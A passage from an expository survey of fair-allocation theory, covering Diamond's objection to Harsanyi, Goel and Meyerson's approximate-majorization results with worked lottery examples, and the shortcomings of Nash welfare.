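| Other p-means (p below 1) | bUᵢ: a common change of unit, with zeros fixed | Levels, gains and ratios |
| Lorenz dominance | a + bUᵢ: a common change of unit and zero | Levels and gains |

For lotteries, Uᵢ is person i's expected utility. This matters for the minimum because, for example, averaging the square roots of the responses' utilities is not the same as taking the square root of their average utility.

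An approximation factor is a ratio of welfare levels, so it can change even when the ranking of outcomes does not. If the best achievable sum is S* and a policy achieves S, its factor is S*/S. Adding c to one person's utility in every outcome preserves the ranking by sum but changes the factor to (S* + c)/(S + c). Squaring everyone's expected utility preserves the rankings by minimum and by geometric mean, but turns a factor of 2 into a factor of 4 for both. But changing the unit of each person's utility separately multiplies the geometric mean by the same number in every outcome, so it changes neither the ranking by geometric mean nor the factor.

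A guarantee for every symmetric concave welfare function may not hold after people's utilities are rescaled by different factors, because it has to cover every prefix sum Pₖ(U), the total of the k lowest utilities. It bounds the ratio Pₖ(U)/Pₖ*, where Pₖ* is the largest achievable value of that sum. Sorting people by utility requires comparable utility levels, adding their utilities requires a common unit, and dividing the totals requires a fixed zero. In general, these ratios stay the same only if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number.

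Goel and colleagues measure utility as each person's gain over receiving nothing, which makes "receiving nothing" the zero for everyone. Their fairness ratio is the smallest share of the best achievable welfare that an outcome reaches under any function in the class. They prove that changing each person's zero separately leaves this ratio unchanged, because any constant added to a person's utility cancels. The ratio therefore seems at first to need less information for comparing people, and they describe the comparisons they need as "very limited". But d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey lists no condition that provides strictly more information than the one the ratio requires.

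Goel and colleagues prove that the fairness ratio cannot fall when everyone's utilities go through the same increasing concave function, provided that function leaves zero at zero. Applying a symmetric concave welfare function after such a transformation produces another function of the same class, which the original guarantee already covered. The guarantee therefore also holds if a planner has understated, equally for everyone, how quickly extra benefits lose their value, but it may fail if the planner has misjudged the units of different people's utilities.

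### Diamond's objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond raised another objection to Harsanyi's theorem, unrelated to units. He denied that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers's survey illustrates the problem using identical twins, a fair coin and three possible decisions. The last two columns show the results of applying the minimum before and after the coin lands.

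| Decision | Utilities if heads | Utilities if tails | Expected utilities | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected value of the realised minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first twin always gets one unit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The coin decides which twin gets it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both get one unit, or neither does | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

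The expected utilities add up to 1 in every row, so the utilitarian sum ranks the three decisions equally. Diamond thought the coin toss better than always favouring the first twin, since it gives the second twin a fair chance. Harsanyi's second assumption rules out this preference. If society is indifferent about which twin gets the unit, it must also be indifferent between choosing a twin outright and tossing a coin.

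Harsanyi replied that people should take the same attitude to risk in impartial choices as in private ones. An impartial observer with an equal chance of being either twin has a one-half chance of getting the unit under each of the first two decisions, so has no reason to prefer the toss. Diamond's supporters answer that a society may dislike inequality between people more than each person dislikes risk. Another defence of Harsanyi counts fairness as part of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss differs from never having had a chance. Preferring the toss then no longer conflicts with expected utility, but the theorem also rules out less, because almost any preference fits if the outcomes are described in enough detail.

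Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal gave up the assumption in 1992. They kept expected utility for individuals. But when society ranks two lotteries equally and two people have opposite preferences about them, they required society to prefer a coin toss between the lotteries to either one. No utilitarian sum satisfies this requirement. Their conditions lead to a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

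An *ex ante* judge evaluates people's expected utilities, while an *ex post* judge evaluates what they actually receive. Every symmetric concave function of expected utilities ranks the second decision, the coin toss, at least as high as the first, which always favours the first twin. The geometric mean and the minimum rank it strictly higher. But all these functions rank the second and third decisions equally, because their expected utilities are identical. An ex post judge who dislikes inequality prefers the third decision, in which the twins always end up equal, but is indifferent between the first two, because one twin gets everything in both.

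Many people would rank the third decision first, the coin toss second and the fixed favourite last. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed averaging the two approaches. Averaging the last two columns of the table produces the same ranking, with 1/2 for the third decision, 1/4 for the coin toss and 0 for the fixed favourite.

A further difficulty for the ex ante approach is that someone who preferred a coin toss to simply giving the first twin the unit seems to have the same reason to toss again after the first twin wins. The natural answer is that the second twin has already had a fair chance, but then the history of a decision matters as well as the prospects that remain. Repetition eases the conflict, since each twin would actually receive about fifty units over a hundred separate tosses.

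## The proof that one allocation can approximate all of them (1999–2006)

In the late 1990s, computer scientists dividing up the capacity of communication networks faced a conflict between maximizing total bandwidth and maximizing the smallest share. Bandwidth is easier to compare across people than welfare, because a megabit per second is the same quantity on every connection and zero bandwidth is the same for everyone. This didn't remove the conflict, but within a few years computer scientists proved that one allocation can come reasonably close to the best under every symmetric concave welfare function.

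### Fair shares of a network

The usual standard for sharing a network was max-min fairness. An allocation meets it if no connection can get more bandwidth without taking some from a connection that has the same amount or less. Most earlier research took each connection's route as given and worked out the fair shares. In *Fairness in routing and load balancing*, first presented in 1999, Kleinberg, Rabani and Tardos (2001) let the planner choose the routes as well, and looked for those that make the resulting shares as fair as possible.

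Max-min fairness can greatly reduce a network's total throughput. Suppose 100 links, each with a capacity of 1, form a line. One hundred long connections run along the whole line, and each link also carries one short connection. Every link serves 101 connections, so the max-min fair allocation gives each connection 1/101, and the total is just under 2. If the long connections got nothing, each short one could have a full unit and the total would be 100.

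Ashish Goel, Adam Meyerson and Serge Plotkin noticed this problem while designing methods that assign routes as requests arrive. In a report on the project, *Optimization Problems in High-Speed Networks*, Plotkin (2002) concludes that exact max-min fairness rules out any guarantee of getting near the best total. But approximate fairness may reduce the total much less. Suppose every connection in the line network gets the average of what it gets under the two allocations above. The long connections then have half of their max-min share and the total is about 51, so neither objective loses more than half of its best value.

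Kleinberg and his co-authors suggested defining approximate fairness by the bandwidth of the worst-off connection, then the total for the two worst-off, and so on. These are the prefix sums of the Lorenz test, though they arrived at them in a different way. Buchbinder and Naor, in *Fair Online Load Balancing* (2006), and Plotkin both credit them with the idea. According to Goel and Meyerson, the first paper on the online routing problem used prefix sums, but the researchers did not realise that these were related to majorization. Goel, Meyerson and Plotkin made the connection in a second paper in 2001.

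Kumar and Kleinberg (2006), in *Fairness Measures for Resource Allocation*, studied a stricter requirement. When the shares are sorted from smallest to largest, each must be within a common factor of the most that any allocation achieves at that position. In the three-response example, the best possible values for the lowest, middle and highest utilities are 3/4, 3 and 12. The lottery (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gives utilities (4.8, 1.2, 0.3), which is 40 per cent of the best at every position, and no lottery achieves a higher percentage at all three. Kumar and Kleinberg emphasised that although a best allocation for one objective always exists in the problems they studied, there is no prior reason why one allocation should be close to the best for all of them.

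### From every welfare function to n prefix sums

Let Pₖ* be the largest value of the prefix sum Pₖ that any achievable utility vector has. Different vectors may attain these maxima for different k. Goel and Meyerson proved that for any achievable vector U and any α of at least 1,

The inequality W(U) ≥ W(V)/α holds for every symmetric concave welfare function W and every achievable V exactly when Pₖ(U) ≥ Pₖ*/α for every k from 1 to n.

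The property on the right is approximate majorization. When α = 1, it is the exact dominance of the Lorenz test, applied to all achievable vectors at once. Checking it takes n divisions, even though the left side covers infinitely many welfare functions.

In the three-response example, the maxima are (P₁*, P₂*, P₃*) = (3/4, 3, 12), attained respectively by the max-min optimum, the lottery (1/4, 3/4, 0) and the utilitarian optimum. The fair coin toss between the max-min and utilitarian optima, with utilities (6.375, 0.375, 0.375), falls short of these maxima by factors of 2, 4 and 1.68. By the theorem, the largest of these, 4, is the coin toss's approximation factor for the whole class of symmetric concave welfare functions.

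One direction of the proof is short because the prefix sums belong to the class. An allocation within a factor α for every function in the class is therefore within α for each prefix sum.

For the other direction, suppose every prefix sum of U is at least Pₖ*/α. Multiplying U by α multiplies each prefix sum by α, so the prefix sums of αU are at least as large as those of any achievable V. The dominance theorem then gives W(αU) ≥ W(V). For the coin toss, 4U is (25.5, 1.5, 1.5), with prefix sums (1.5, 3, 28.5) against the maxima (0.75, 3, 12). The argument holds even though no lottery can produce this vector, because W is defined for every non-negative vector.

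It remains to get back from αU to U. The vector U lies on the line between αU and the zero vector, with weight 1/α on αU. Concavity therefore gives

W(U) ≥ (1/α)W(αU) + (1 − 1/α)W(0) = W(αU)/α ≥ W(V)/α,

where the equality uses W(0) = 0.

The dominance theorem uses concavity to ensure that transfers from richer to poorer do not lower welfare, and the last step of the argument uses it to ensure that dividing everyone's utility by α divides welfare by at most α. The raw product of utilities has the first property but not the second, so the guarantee covers Nash welfare only when it is measured by the geometric mean.

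The condition at zero is just as necessary. Suppose a planner subtracts 7 from the sum of utilities. The function is still symmetric and concave but is now negative at the zero vector. The utilitarian optimum then scores 5, which is 40 times the coin toss's score of 0.125. A positive value at zero does no harm, because the term the proof drops could only help.

Some familiar objectives fail the condition, including the sum of logarithms, which has no finite value at zero. Cho and Goel (2005) note in *Pricing for Fairness* that TCP Vegas, a version of the protocol that controls internet traffic, maximises this sum. For objectives that fail the condition, they keep a weaker guarantee, W(U) ≥ W(V/α), which means that the allocation U is at least as good as any alternative V with everyone's utility divided by α. For the sum of logarithms, this puts U at most n log α below the best value. The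 guarantee then bounds the shortfall as a difference instead of a ratio, which suits a function whose zero has no special meaning.

### Averaging gives a factor of n

The theorem reduces the search for a compromise to a problem about n numbers, but it does not show that a good compromise exists. To prove that one does, Goel and Meyerson assumed that utilities are non-negative and that the achievable utility vectors form a convex set, as they do when a developer can randomise.

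The proof rests on what averaging does to a prefix sum. Take several achievable vectors and average them. Now pick out the k people who are worst off in the average. In each of the original vectors, these k people together have at least as much as that vector's own k worst-off, because no group of k can have less. Averaging over the vectors gives

Pₖ(average) ≥ average of the Pₖ values.

When different people are at the bottom in different vectors, averaging helps the bottom of the distribution more than this inequality requires.

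For each k from 1 to n, some achievable vector maximises the k-th prefix sum. By convexity, the average of these n vectors is also achievable. Its k-th prefix sum is at least Pₖ*/n, because one of the vectors attains Pₖ* and the others contribute at least zero. So there is always an allocation with a factor of at most n.

In the example, the three vectors (3/4, 3/4, 3/4), (3, 3, 0) and (12, 0, 0) average to (5.25, 1.25, 0.25). The developer can get this average by choosing one of the three lotteries at random, which is the same as using the single lottery (7/16, 5/16, 1/4). The prefix sums are (0.25, 1.5, 6.75), so the factors are 3, 2 and 1.78. Only the first vector gives the worst-off stakeholder anything, so the average does no better here than the bound of 3.

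A factor of 3 may be tolerable, but for a million stakeholders the same argument promises only a millionth of the best welfare.

### Keeping only a few of the optima

Averaging loses so much because every optimum gets a share of the probability, even one that nearly duplicates another. Goel and Meyerson reduced the loss by discarding most of the optima.

Define the per-person optimum aₖ = Pₖ*/k, the highest average utility that the k worst-off people can have. It never falls as k grows. In the vector that attains aₖ, the (k + 1)-th lowest utility is at least the average of the k lowest, so the average of the k + 1 lowest is at least aₖ. Therefore aₖ₊₁ is also at least aₖ.

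The selection works as follows.

1. Keep the vector that maximises P₁, which is a max-min optimum.
2. Go through k = 2, 3, … in order, comparing aₖ with the per-person optimum of the vector kept most recently.
3. Keep the vector that maximises Pₖ only if aₖ is more than twice as large. Otherwise discard it.

For every prefix sum, at least one kept vector reaches half of the maximum. Suppose the selection discards the vector for k, and that the last vector it kept was for a smaller number j. In that kept vector, the j worst-off people have an average of aⱼ. The k worst-off people in it have at least that average, so their total is at least k × aⱼ. Since aₖ is at most twice aⱼ, this total is at least half of Pₖ*.

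If the selection keeps m vectors, their average reaches at least 1/m of that half. The approximation factor is therefore at most 2m for every prefix sum and, by the equivalence theorem, for every symmetric concave welfare function.

How large can m be? The per-person optimum starts at a₁, the best achievable minimum, and ends at aₙ, the best achievable average. Their ratio is the inhomogeneity of the problem,

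I = aₙ/a₁ = Pₙ*/(nP₁*).

Every vector kept after the first one more than doubles the per-person optimum, and that can happen at most log₂ I times. In the later version by Goel and colleagues, the resulting bound is

α ≤ 2 + 2⌊log₂ I⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

The formula depends on the number of stakeholders only through I. If the best achievable average is 1,000 times the best achievable minimum, some allocation has a factor of at most 20, however many stakeholders there are. The max-min optimum on its own guarantees only a factor of I, here 1,000, since its k worst-off people have at least k × a₁ in total and no allocation can give its k worst-off more than k × aₙ. Averaging the max-min optimum with a few well-chosen alternatives replaces I by its logarithm.

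With few stakeholders, the selection can do worse than the plain average. In the three-response example, the per-person optima are 3/4, 3/2 and 4. The selection discards the second because it is exactly twice the first, not more, and keeps the third. This leaves the max-min and utilitarian optima, whose average is the fair coin toss. Its factor is 4, the argument's upper bound for m = 2, whereas averaging all three vectors gave a factor of 3. The inhomogeneity is 16/3, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 6.

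The formula can be even looser when one person has very little to gain. If the third response were worth one millionth to the third stakeholder instead of 1, then I would be about four million and the formula would allow a factor of 44. But averaging the three optima would still achieve a factor of 3. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) therefore states the general result as the smaller of n and a logarithm. If no response were worth anything to a stakeholder, I would be infinite, but the planner can leave that person out of the calculation, since every allocation gives them the same value.

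In a network where n connections with fixed routes share links of capacity 1, the total is at most n, and the minimum can be at least 1/n because each link carries at most n connections. So I is at most n, and the factor grows no faster than log n. If capacities differ, the bound in Cho and Goel's *Bandwidth Allocation in Networks* (2005) also includes the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest capacity.

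Goel and Meyerson removed that extra term for the problem in which the planner also chooses the routes. A path in a network with n nodes has at most n links, so taking one unit from a connection frees at most n units for the others. Connections with very different bandwidths therefore hardly compete for the same links, so the planner can divide the problem into ranges of bandwidth, solve each range separately and add the solutions together. The resulting approximation factor grows only with log n.

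The logarithmic bound is only an upper limit, and the best compromise's factor may be much smaller. In the line network of 200 connections, I is 50.5 and the formula gives a bound of 12, but the average of the max-min allocation and the allocation with the largest total has a factor of exactly 2 for the whole class of welfare functions.

### Computing the best factor

When linear constraints describe the achievable vectors, as they do for lotteries over a finite list of responses, a planner can use linear programs to find the allocation with the smallest factor instead of settling for an average. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and standard software solves large ones quickly.

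Sorting is the obstacle, because which people are worst off depends on the solution. Goel and Meyerson avoid sorting by introducing a cap r on what each person can count for. For a given k, the program chooses an achievable vector U, the cap r and one variable zᵢ for each person, so as to

maximise z₁ + … + zₙ − (n − k)r, subject to zᵢ ≤ Uᵢ and zᵢ ≤ r for every i.

At the optimum, each zᵢ is the smaller of Uᵢ and r. If r equals the k-th lowest utility, the k worst-off people count in full and the other n − k count for r each, so subtracting (n − k)r leaves Pₖ(U). No other value of r gives more, because the k worst-off count for at most their own utilities and the others for at most r each. So the program's maximum is Pₖ*.

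Solving it for every k gives all n maxima. One further program then chooses U so as to maximise a number φ, with a separate cap and separate z variables for each k, subject to

z₁ₖ + … + zₙₖ − (n − k)rₖ ≥ φPₖ* for every k.

The largest possible φ is the best fairness ratio, and its reciprocal, α = 1/φ, is the smallest possible factor. This last program adds about n² variables and 2n² constraints. That is manageable for a hundred stakeholders, but a million individual users would add about a trillion variables, so in practice one would have to group or sample them.

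The example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the third stakeholder is worst off and the first is best off. The lottery must then satisfy

- p₃ ≥ (3/4)φ,
- p₃ + 4p₂ ≥ 3φ,
- p₃ + 4p₂ + 12p₁ ≥ 12φ.

If all three hold with equality, p₃ = (3/4)φ, p₂ = (9/16)φ and p₁ = (3/4)φ. The probabilities add up to 1 when φ = 16/33. The lottery is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), the utilities are (48/11, 12/11, 4/11), and the factor is 33/16, or about 2.06.

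No lottery can do better, in whatever order it leaves the stakeholders. The probabilities add up to 1, so every lottery satisfies U₁/12 + U₂/4 + U₃ = 1. Reassigning the three utilities so that the lowest gets the weight 1, the middle one 1/4 and the highest 1/12 cannot raise this weighted sum. In terms of prefix sums, that means

(3/4)P₁ + (1/6)P₂ + (1/12)P₃ ≤ 1.

If every Pₖ is at least φPₖ*, the left side is at least φ(9/16 + 1/2 + 1) = (33/16)φ. So φ cannot exceed 16/33.

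| Lottery | Prefix sums | Shortfall factors for P₁, P₂, P₃ | Factor for the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the max-min and utilitarian optima (17/32, 3/32, 3/8) | (0.38, 0.75, 7.13) | 2, 4, 1.68 | 4 |
| Average of all three prefix optima (7/16, 5/16, 1/4) | (0.25, 1.50, 6.75) | 3, 2, 1.78 | 3 |
| Nash optimum (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.33, 1.67, 5.67) | 2.25, 1.80, 2.12 | 2.25 |
| Linear program's solution (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | (0.36, 1.45, 5.82) | 2.06, 2.06, 2.06 | 2.06 |

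Solving the programs requires a central planner who knows every constraint. Cho and Goel replace the planner with prices. Each link starts with a tiny price and each connection with a tiny bandwidth. In every round, each connection whose route has a total price below 1 raises its bandwidth a little, and each link raises its price in response to the new traffic. The process ends when every route's total price is at least 1. A connection needs only the total price of its own route, and nobody needs to specify a welfare function. Cho and Goel prove that the resulting allocation is within a logarithmic factor of optimal for every welfare function in the class. The logarithm is of the number of connections, the number of links or the ratio of the largest to the smallest capacity, whichever is greatest.

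### Why the planner must be able to mix

The equivalence theorem holds for any set of non-negative vectors, but the existence proofs need convexity. Suppose a planner must choose one of two outcomes for two people, without mixing them, and the utilities are (M, 0) and (1, 1), where M is large. Choosing (M, 0) gives a minimum of 0, which is not within any finite factor of the largest minimum, 1. Choosing (1, 1) gives a sum of 2, which is smaller than the largest sum, M, by a factor of M/2. Since M/2 grows without bound, no fixed factor works for both welfare functions at every M.

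An even mixture of the two outcomes has expected utilities ((M + 1)/2, 1/2). Its minimum is half the best possible minimum, and its sum, M/2 + 1, is more than half the best possible sum. The approximation factor is therefore 2, however large M is.

This guarantee concerns expected utilities. After the draw, the two people still have either (M, 0) or (1, 1). The theorem applies equally to networks, where the average can be an actual division of capacity. A link can carry two connections at once, each at half its rate, so both users receive their share.

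### Why costs are different

Goel and Meyerson also asked whether one allocation can approximately minimise every symmetric convex measure of cost. Here the worst-off people are those with the largest costs, so the relevant quantities are the largest cost, the sum of the two largest, and so on. The equivalence theorem has a close counterpart for costs, but there is no general existence theorem, even with convexity.

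Their counterexample is about where to build facilities such as clinics. For example, suppose 5,000 people live in town A, 5,000 live in town B one kilometre away, and one person lives in place C, 100 kilometres from both towns. The budget pays for two clinics.

| Clinics at | Longest journey | Total of all journeys |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 km | 100 km |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 km | 5,000 km |

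Building in both towns makes the longest journey 100 times its minimum, and building at C makes the total 50 times its minimum. With n people and a distance of √n to the remote place, both ratios grow in proportion to √n, so neither a fixed factor nor one that grows logarithmically with n is enough.

Randomising helps little. Suppose the planner builds in both towns with probability p, and otherwise builds at C and in one of the towns, chosen by a coin toss. The resident of C then expects to travel 100p kilometres. The largest expected journey is smallest, at about half a kilometre, when p is about 1/200. The total is smallest when p is 1. The best compromise is p = 1/5, where each measure is still about 40 times its minimum.

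The existence proof fails for costs at the averaging step. Benefits are never negative, so the average of m benefit vectors keeps at least 1/m of the benefits in any one of them. Costs have no upper bound, so a single bad vector can make the average of m cost vectors enormous, even after its costs are divided by m.

A planner could try to restore the theorem by counting benefits instead, for example by defining each person's utility as 100 minus the length of their journey. With clinics at A and C, everyone's utility is then either 99 or 100, so this placement falls short of the optimum by at most about one per cent under any symmetric concave welfare function. The journeys are as long as before. The factor is close to 1 only because the new zero is so far from any outcome under consideration that a long journey counts as a small loss from a large total. A good approximation factor for benefits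 is therefore no evidence that a policy keeps harms close to their minimum.

For facilities, Goel and Meyerson avoided the problem by relaxing the budget. They select about log n of the optimal plans by the same doubling rule, but build all the facilities in those plans instead of averaging the plans. Each person can then use the nearest facility, so adding a plan never makes a journey longer. This brings every cost measure within a constant factor of its minimum, but requires about log n times the original budget. Kumar and Kleinberg had already shown that some overspending is unavoidable.

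Other cost problems have enough structure to need no such concession. In one, each job can run on only some of the available computers. Goel and Meyerson's method solves linear programs and then rounds the solution so that each job runs on a single computer. For every k, the k largest loads in the resulting assignment add up to at most twice the smallest total possible.

### Compromise through information

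The method has more recently appeared in a problem where the planner does not control the allocation. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2024), in *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection*, study a decision maker, such as an employer, who always picks the candidate with the highest expected quality. An intermediary knows the candidates' true qualities and decides how much to reveal, for example by designing the application form. A candidate's utility is their quality if the decision maker picks them and zero otherwise.

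Revealing more does not always make the outcome fairer. Suppose one candidate's quality is known to be 3, while another's is equally likely to be 1 or 4. With no further information, the second candidate's expected quality is 2.5, so the employer always picks the first. The expected utilities are then (3, 0). Revealing the second candidate's quality changes them to (1.5, 2). A coarser signal could label the second candidate "competitive" whenever their quality is 4 and half the time when it is 1. A candidate with this label has an expected quality of exactly 3. The label appears three quarters of the time, and the employer is then indifferent, so the intermediary can recommend either candidate.

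Banerjee and colleagues build their policy from signals of this kind, which bring as many candidates as possible to a common expected quality. If V is the ratio of the highest possible quality to the lowest, the policy comes within a factor proportional to log V of the optimum for every symmetric concave welfare function, provided the employer will accept a candidate slightly below the best. They also prove that no policy can achieve a constant factor for all V.

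Bai and colleagues extend the result from picking one candidate to dividing resources under certain caps, such as limits on the research funding one institution or field can receive. They compute the allocation with Goel and Meyerson's linear program, but the general existence theorem doesn't give them a useful bound. In their setting the best average can be exponentially larger than the best minimum, so the logarithm of I may be as large as n. Their own proof uses the special structure of the caps to get a factor that depends on the range of qualities and on how closely the decision maker maximises, but not on the number of candidates. They also construct constraints without that structure for which the factor must grow in proportion to n, even though every candidate's quality is known and identical.

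## How good the best compromise is, and how far Nash welfare falls short (2007–2011)

The fairness ratio of Goel and colleagues measures how good the best compromise is in a particular problem. Researchers can also use it to evaluate the Nash optimum, which many regard as the natural balance between the sum and the minimum.

### The fairness ratio

The fairness ratio φ(U), the reciprocal of the approximation factor, is the smallest share of the best achievable welfare that U reaches under any symmetric concave welfare function. By the equivalence theorem, only the prefix sums matter:

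φ(U) = the smallest of P₁(U)/P₁*, P₂(U)/P₂*, …, Pₙ(U)/Pₙ*.

The fairness ratio φ is itself a symmetric concave welfare function. Each prefix sum is symmetric and concave, and these properties are preserved when we divide it by the constant Pₖ* and take the minimum of several such functions. A planner who maximises φ has therefore still chosen a welfare function, though it is a safe substitute for all the others.

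In the food example, the first person's utility is the square root of their share, and the second person's is half the square root of theirs. The highest possible minimum utility is P₁* = 1/√5, or about 0.447, and the highest possible sum of utilities is P₂* = √5/2, or about 1.118.

| Allocation | First person's share of the food | Utilities | P₁/P₁* | P₂/P₂* | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
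| Utilitarian optimum | 80% | (0.894, 0.224) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nash optimum | 50% | (0.707, 0.354) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Best compromise | 36% | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Max-min optimum | 20% | (0.447, 0.447) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The best compromise has utilities of 3/5 and 2/5 and a fairness ratio of 2/√5. It gives most of the food to the person who benefits less from it, though not as much as max-min would. The max-min optimum scores slightly higher than the Nash optimum here.

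Goel and colleagues connect this solution to a bargaining rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 as an alternative to Nash's. For two people, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could get. In the food problem, the largest possible gains are 1 and 1/2, so the rule splits the food evenly, as Nash's does.

The best compromise follows the same rule with different reference gains. Let y₁ be the lower utility and y₂ the higher. When the two prefix ratios are equal,

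y₁/P₁* = (y₁ + y₂)/P₂*, and therefore y₁/P₁* = y₂/(P₂* − P₁*).

The reference gains are now P₁* for the worse-off person and P₂* − P₁* for the better-off one. In the food problem these are 0.447 and 0.671, and the utilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are each 89 per cent of the corresponding gain. The reference gains are fictitious because they need not equal anyone's actual maximum.

The fairness ratio, like Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, gives up Nash's independence condition, under which removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged. In the three-response example, the best compromise is the lottery (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Suppose the developer now caps the first response's probability at one half. That lottery is still allowed, but the largest achievable sum falls from 12 to 8, so the sum becomes easier to approximate. The best compromise moves to about (0.24, 0.33, 0.43), while the Nash optimum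 stays at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A developer who uses the fairness ratio must therefore be careful about which options count as achievable, including ones nobody intends to use.

The starting point also matters, because the ratio measures gains from it. Goel and colleagues repeat the food example in a richer country, where each person already has one unit of food and the planner divides one more between them. The best compromise gives the first person 47 per cent of the extra food, and the fairness ratio falls to about 0.80. They regard the more even split as reasonable because an extra meal matters less to people who are well fed. But the first person starts with twice the second person's utility, and the ratio leaves out that difference, so a planner who cares about it would need to measure utility from a different zero point.

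### Why the logarithm cannot be removed

In general, the best compromise has a fairness ratio φ of at least 1/(2 + 2⌊log₂ I⌋), where the inhomogeneity I is the best average utility divided by the best minimum utility. An irrigation problem from Goel and colleagues shows that the logarithm cannot be replaced with a constant.

An aqueduct holds one unit of water for n farmers, and some of it leaks on the way. Of the water sent to the i-th farmer, a fraction 1/i arrives, and each farmer's utility is the amount they receive. The arithmetic is the same for a lottery over n responses in which the i-th response is worth 1/i to the i-th stakeholder and nothing to anyone else.

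Giving all the water to the first farmer produces the largest total, 1. If every farmer receives the same amount, each gets 2/(n(n + 1)). So I = (n + 1)/2.

The water needed for a given set of utilities is smallest when the best-off farmer is the cheapest to supply, the next best-off is the second cheapest, and so on. The i-th highest utility then costs i units of water per unit delivered. It also appears in exactly i of the n prefix sums: the highest utility is only in Pₙ, the second highest is in Pₙ and Pₙ₋₁, and so on. The budget therefore implies

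P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≤ 1.

If every Pₖ is at least φPₖ*, then φ times the sum of the maxima, P₁* + … + Pₙ*, is at most 1, so the approximation factor is at least that sum.

That sum grows without limit. For any j from 1 to n/2, supplying only the 2j cheapest farmers, with equal delivered amounts, gives each of them 1/(j(2j + 1)). Leaving out the j best-off farmers removes half of these, so the remaining n − j farmers have a total of 1/(2j + 1). With j = 0 the total is 1. The sum of the maxima is therefore at least 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which has about n/2 terms and grows like half the natural logarithm of n.

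This lower limit can be achieved. Goel and colleagues prove that when the only constraint is a budget with a different cost per person, the best compromise reaches the same fraction of every Pₖ*. The best factor for the farmers is then exactly the sum of the maxima, which gives these values.

| Farmers | Inhomogeneity I | Upper bound from the formula | Best possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.06 |
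| 100 | 50.5 | 12 | 3.19 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 38 | 7.79 |

The formula overstates the loss severalfold, but the loss does grow. The max-min optimum would do far worse than the best compromise, since its factor in this problem equals I.

The guarantee is stronger when farmers differ less in how much of their water arrives. In a second version of the irrigation problem, the share that arrives rises evenly from 1/n for the worst-placed farmer to all of it for the best-placed. The inhomogeneity is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is only about 14 for a million farmers, so the formula guarantees a factor of at most 8. Goel and colleagues expect many practical problems to resemble this version.

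The prefix ratios can differ when there are several constraints. In one of their examples, person A's utility plus twice person C's can be at most 3, and person B's can be at most 1. The best compromise gives A, B and C utilities of 1.4, 1 and 0.8. It reaches 80 per cent of P₁* and P₃* but 90 per cent of P₂*, because lowering B's utility cannot raise A's or C's.

### Testing Nash welfare as the compromise

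In *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage*, Barman, Krishna and colleagues (2022) give the usual argument for Nash welfare, which is that it balances the sum and the minimum of utilities. It favours transfers to people who are worse off, but not when the recipient gains much less than the giver loses. Its optimality condition shows how reliable this balance is.

Let x be the utility vector of the Nash optimum, with every entry positive, and let y be any other achievable vector. Mixing in a small probability ε of y changes person i's utility by ε(yᵢ − xᵢ), and so changes its logarithm by about ε(yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ. The Nash optimum maximises the sum of the logarithms, so these changes cannot add up to more than zero. Therefore

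y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ + … + yₙ/xₙ ≤ n for every achievable y.

Conversely, if the ratios average at most 1, their geometric mean is also at most 1, so y cannot have a larger product than x. Network engineers call this condition proportional fairness, a name that *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) traces to a 1998 paper by Kelly and colleagues.

No single ratio in the sum can exceed n, so multiplying the Nash utilities by n would make everyone at least as well off as under any alternative. The Nash optimum therefore has a factor of at most n for every function in the class. Averaging the n prefix optima gives the same guarantee. The condition also implies that at most n/10 people could be ten times better off under any one alternative.

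But those few may include the worst-off person. If the max-min optimum gives everyone at least m, using that optimum as y in the condition shows that the harmonic mean of the Nash utilities is at least m, but it guarantees only that the lowest of them is at least m/n.

An example with 100 stakeholders comes close to half of that limit. Response A is worth 1 to 99 people and 0.01 to the last person. Response B is worth 100/199, or about 0.503, to everybody. If x is the vector for A and y the vector for B, the sum of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ is

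100 × (100/199) + 99 × (100/199) = 100.

The condition holds with equality, so the Nash optimum is to give A every time. The last person then gets 0.01, about one-fiftieth of what B would give them. Moving slightly towards B would raise that person's utility at a proportional rate of about 49.25, but it would lower the utility of each of the other 99 at a rate of nearly one half, for a total of about 49.25. The example does not depend on this exact tie. If B were worth 0.55 to everyone, the Nash optimum would still give B a probability of only about 0.4 per cent.

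A fair coin toss between A and B avoids nearly all of the damage. It gives the last person 0.256 and everyone else 0.751. It reaches 51 per cent of the best minimum and 75 per cent of the best sum, and is within a factor of 2 of the best on every prefix sum in between. Choosing B with a probability of about two thirds does better, coming within a factor of 1.49 of the best for every welfare function in the class.

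The sum and the minimum hardly conflict here. The best average is less than twice the best minimum, so even the max-min optimum, which always gives B, has a factor below 2. The Nash optimum does badly because it is scale-invariant. It would not change if both responses were worth a hundred times more to the last person. So when utilities have a common unit, it discards the information about scale that would reveal the problem.

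The irrigation problem shows the opposite failure. With 100 farmers, the Nash optimum sends each farmer one hundredth of the water. The worst-off farmer still receives about half of the max-min amount, but most of the water leaks away, and the total delivered is about 5 per cent of the maximum.

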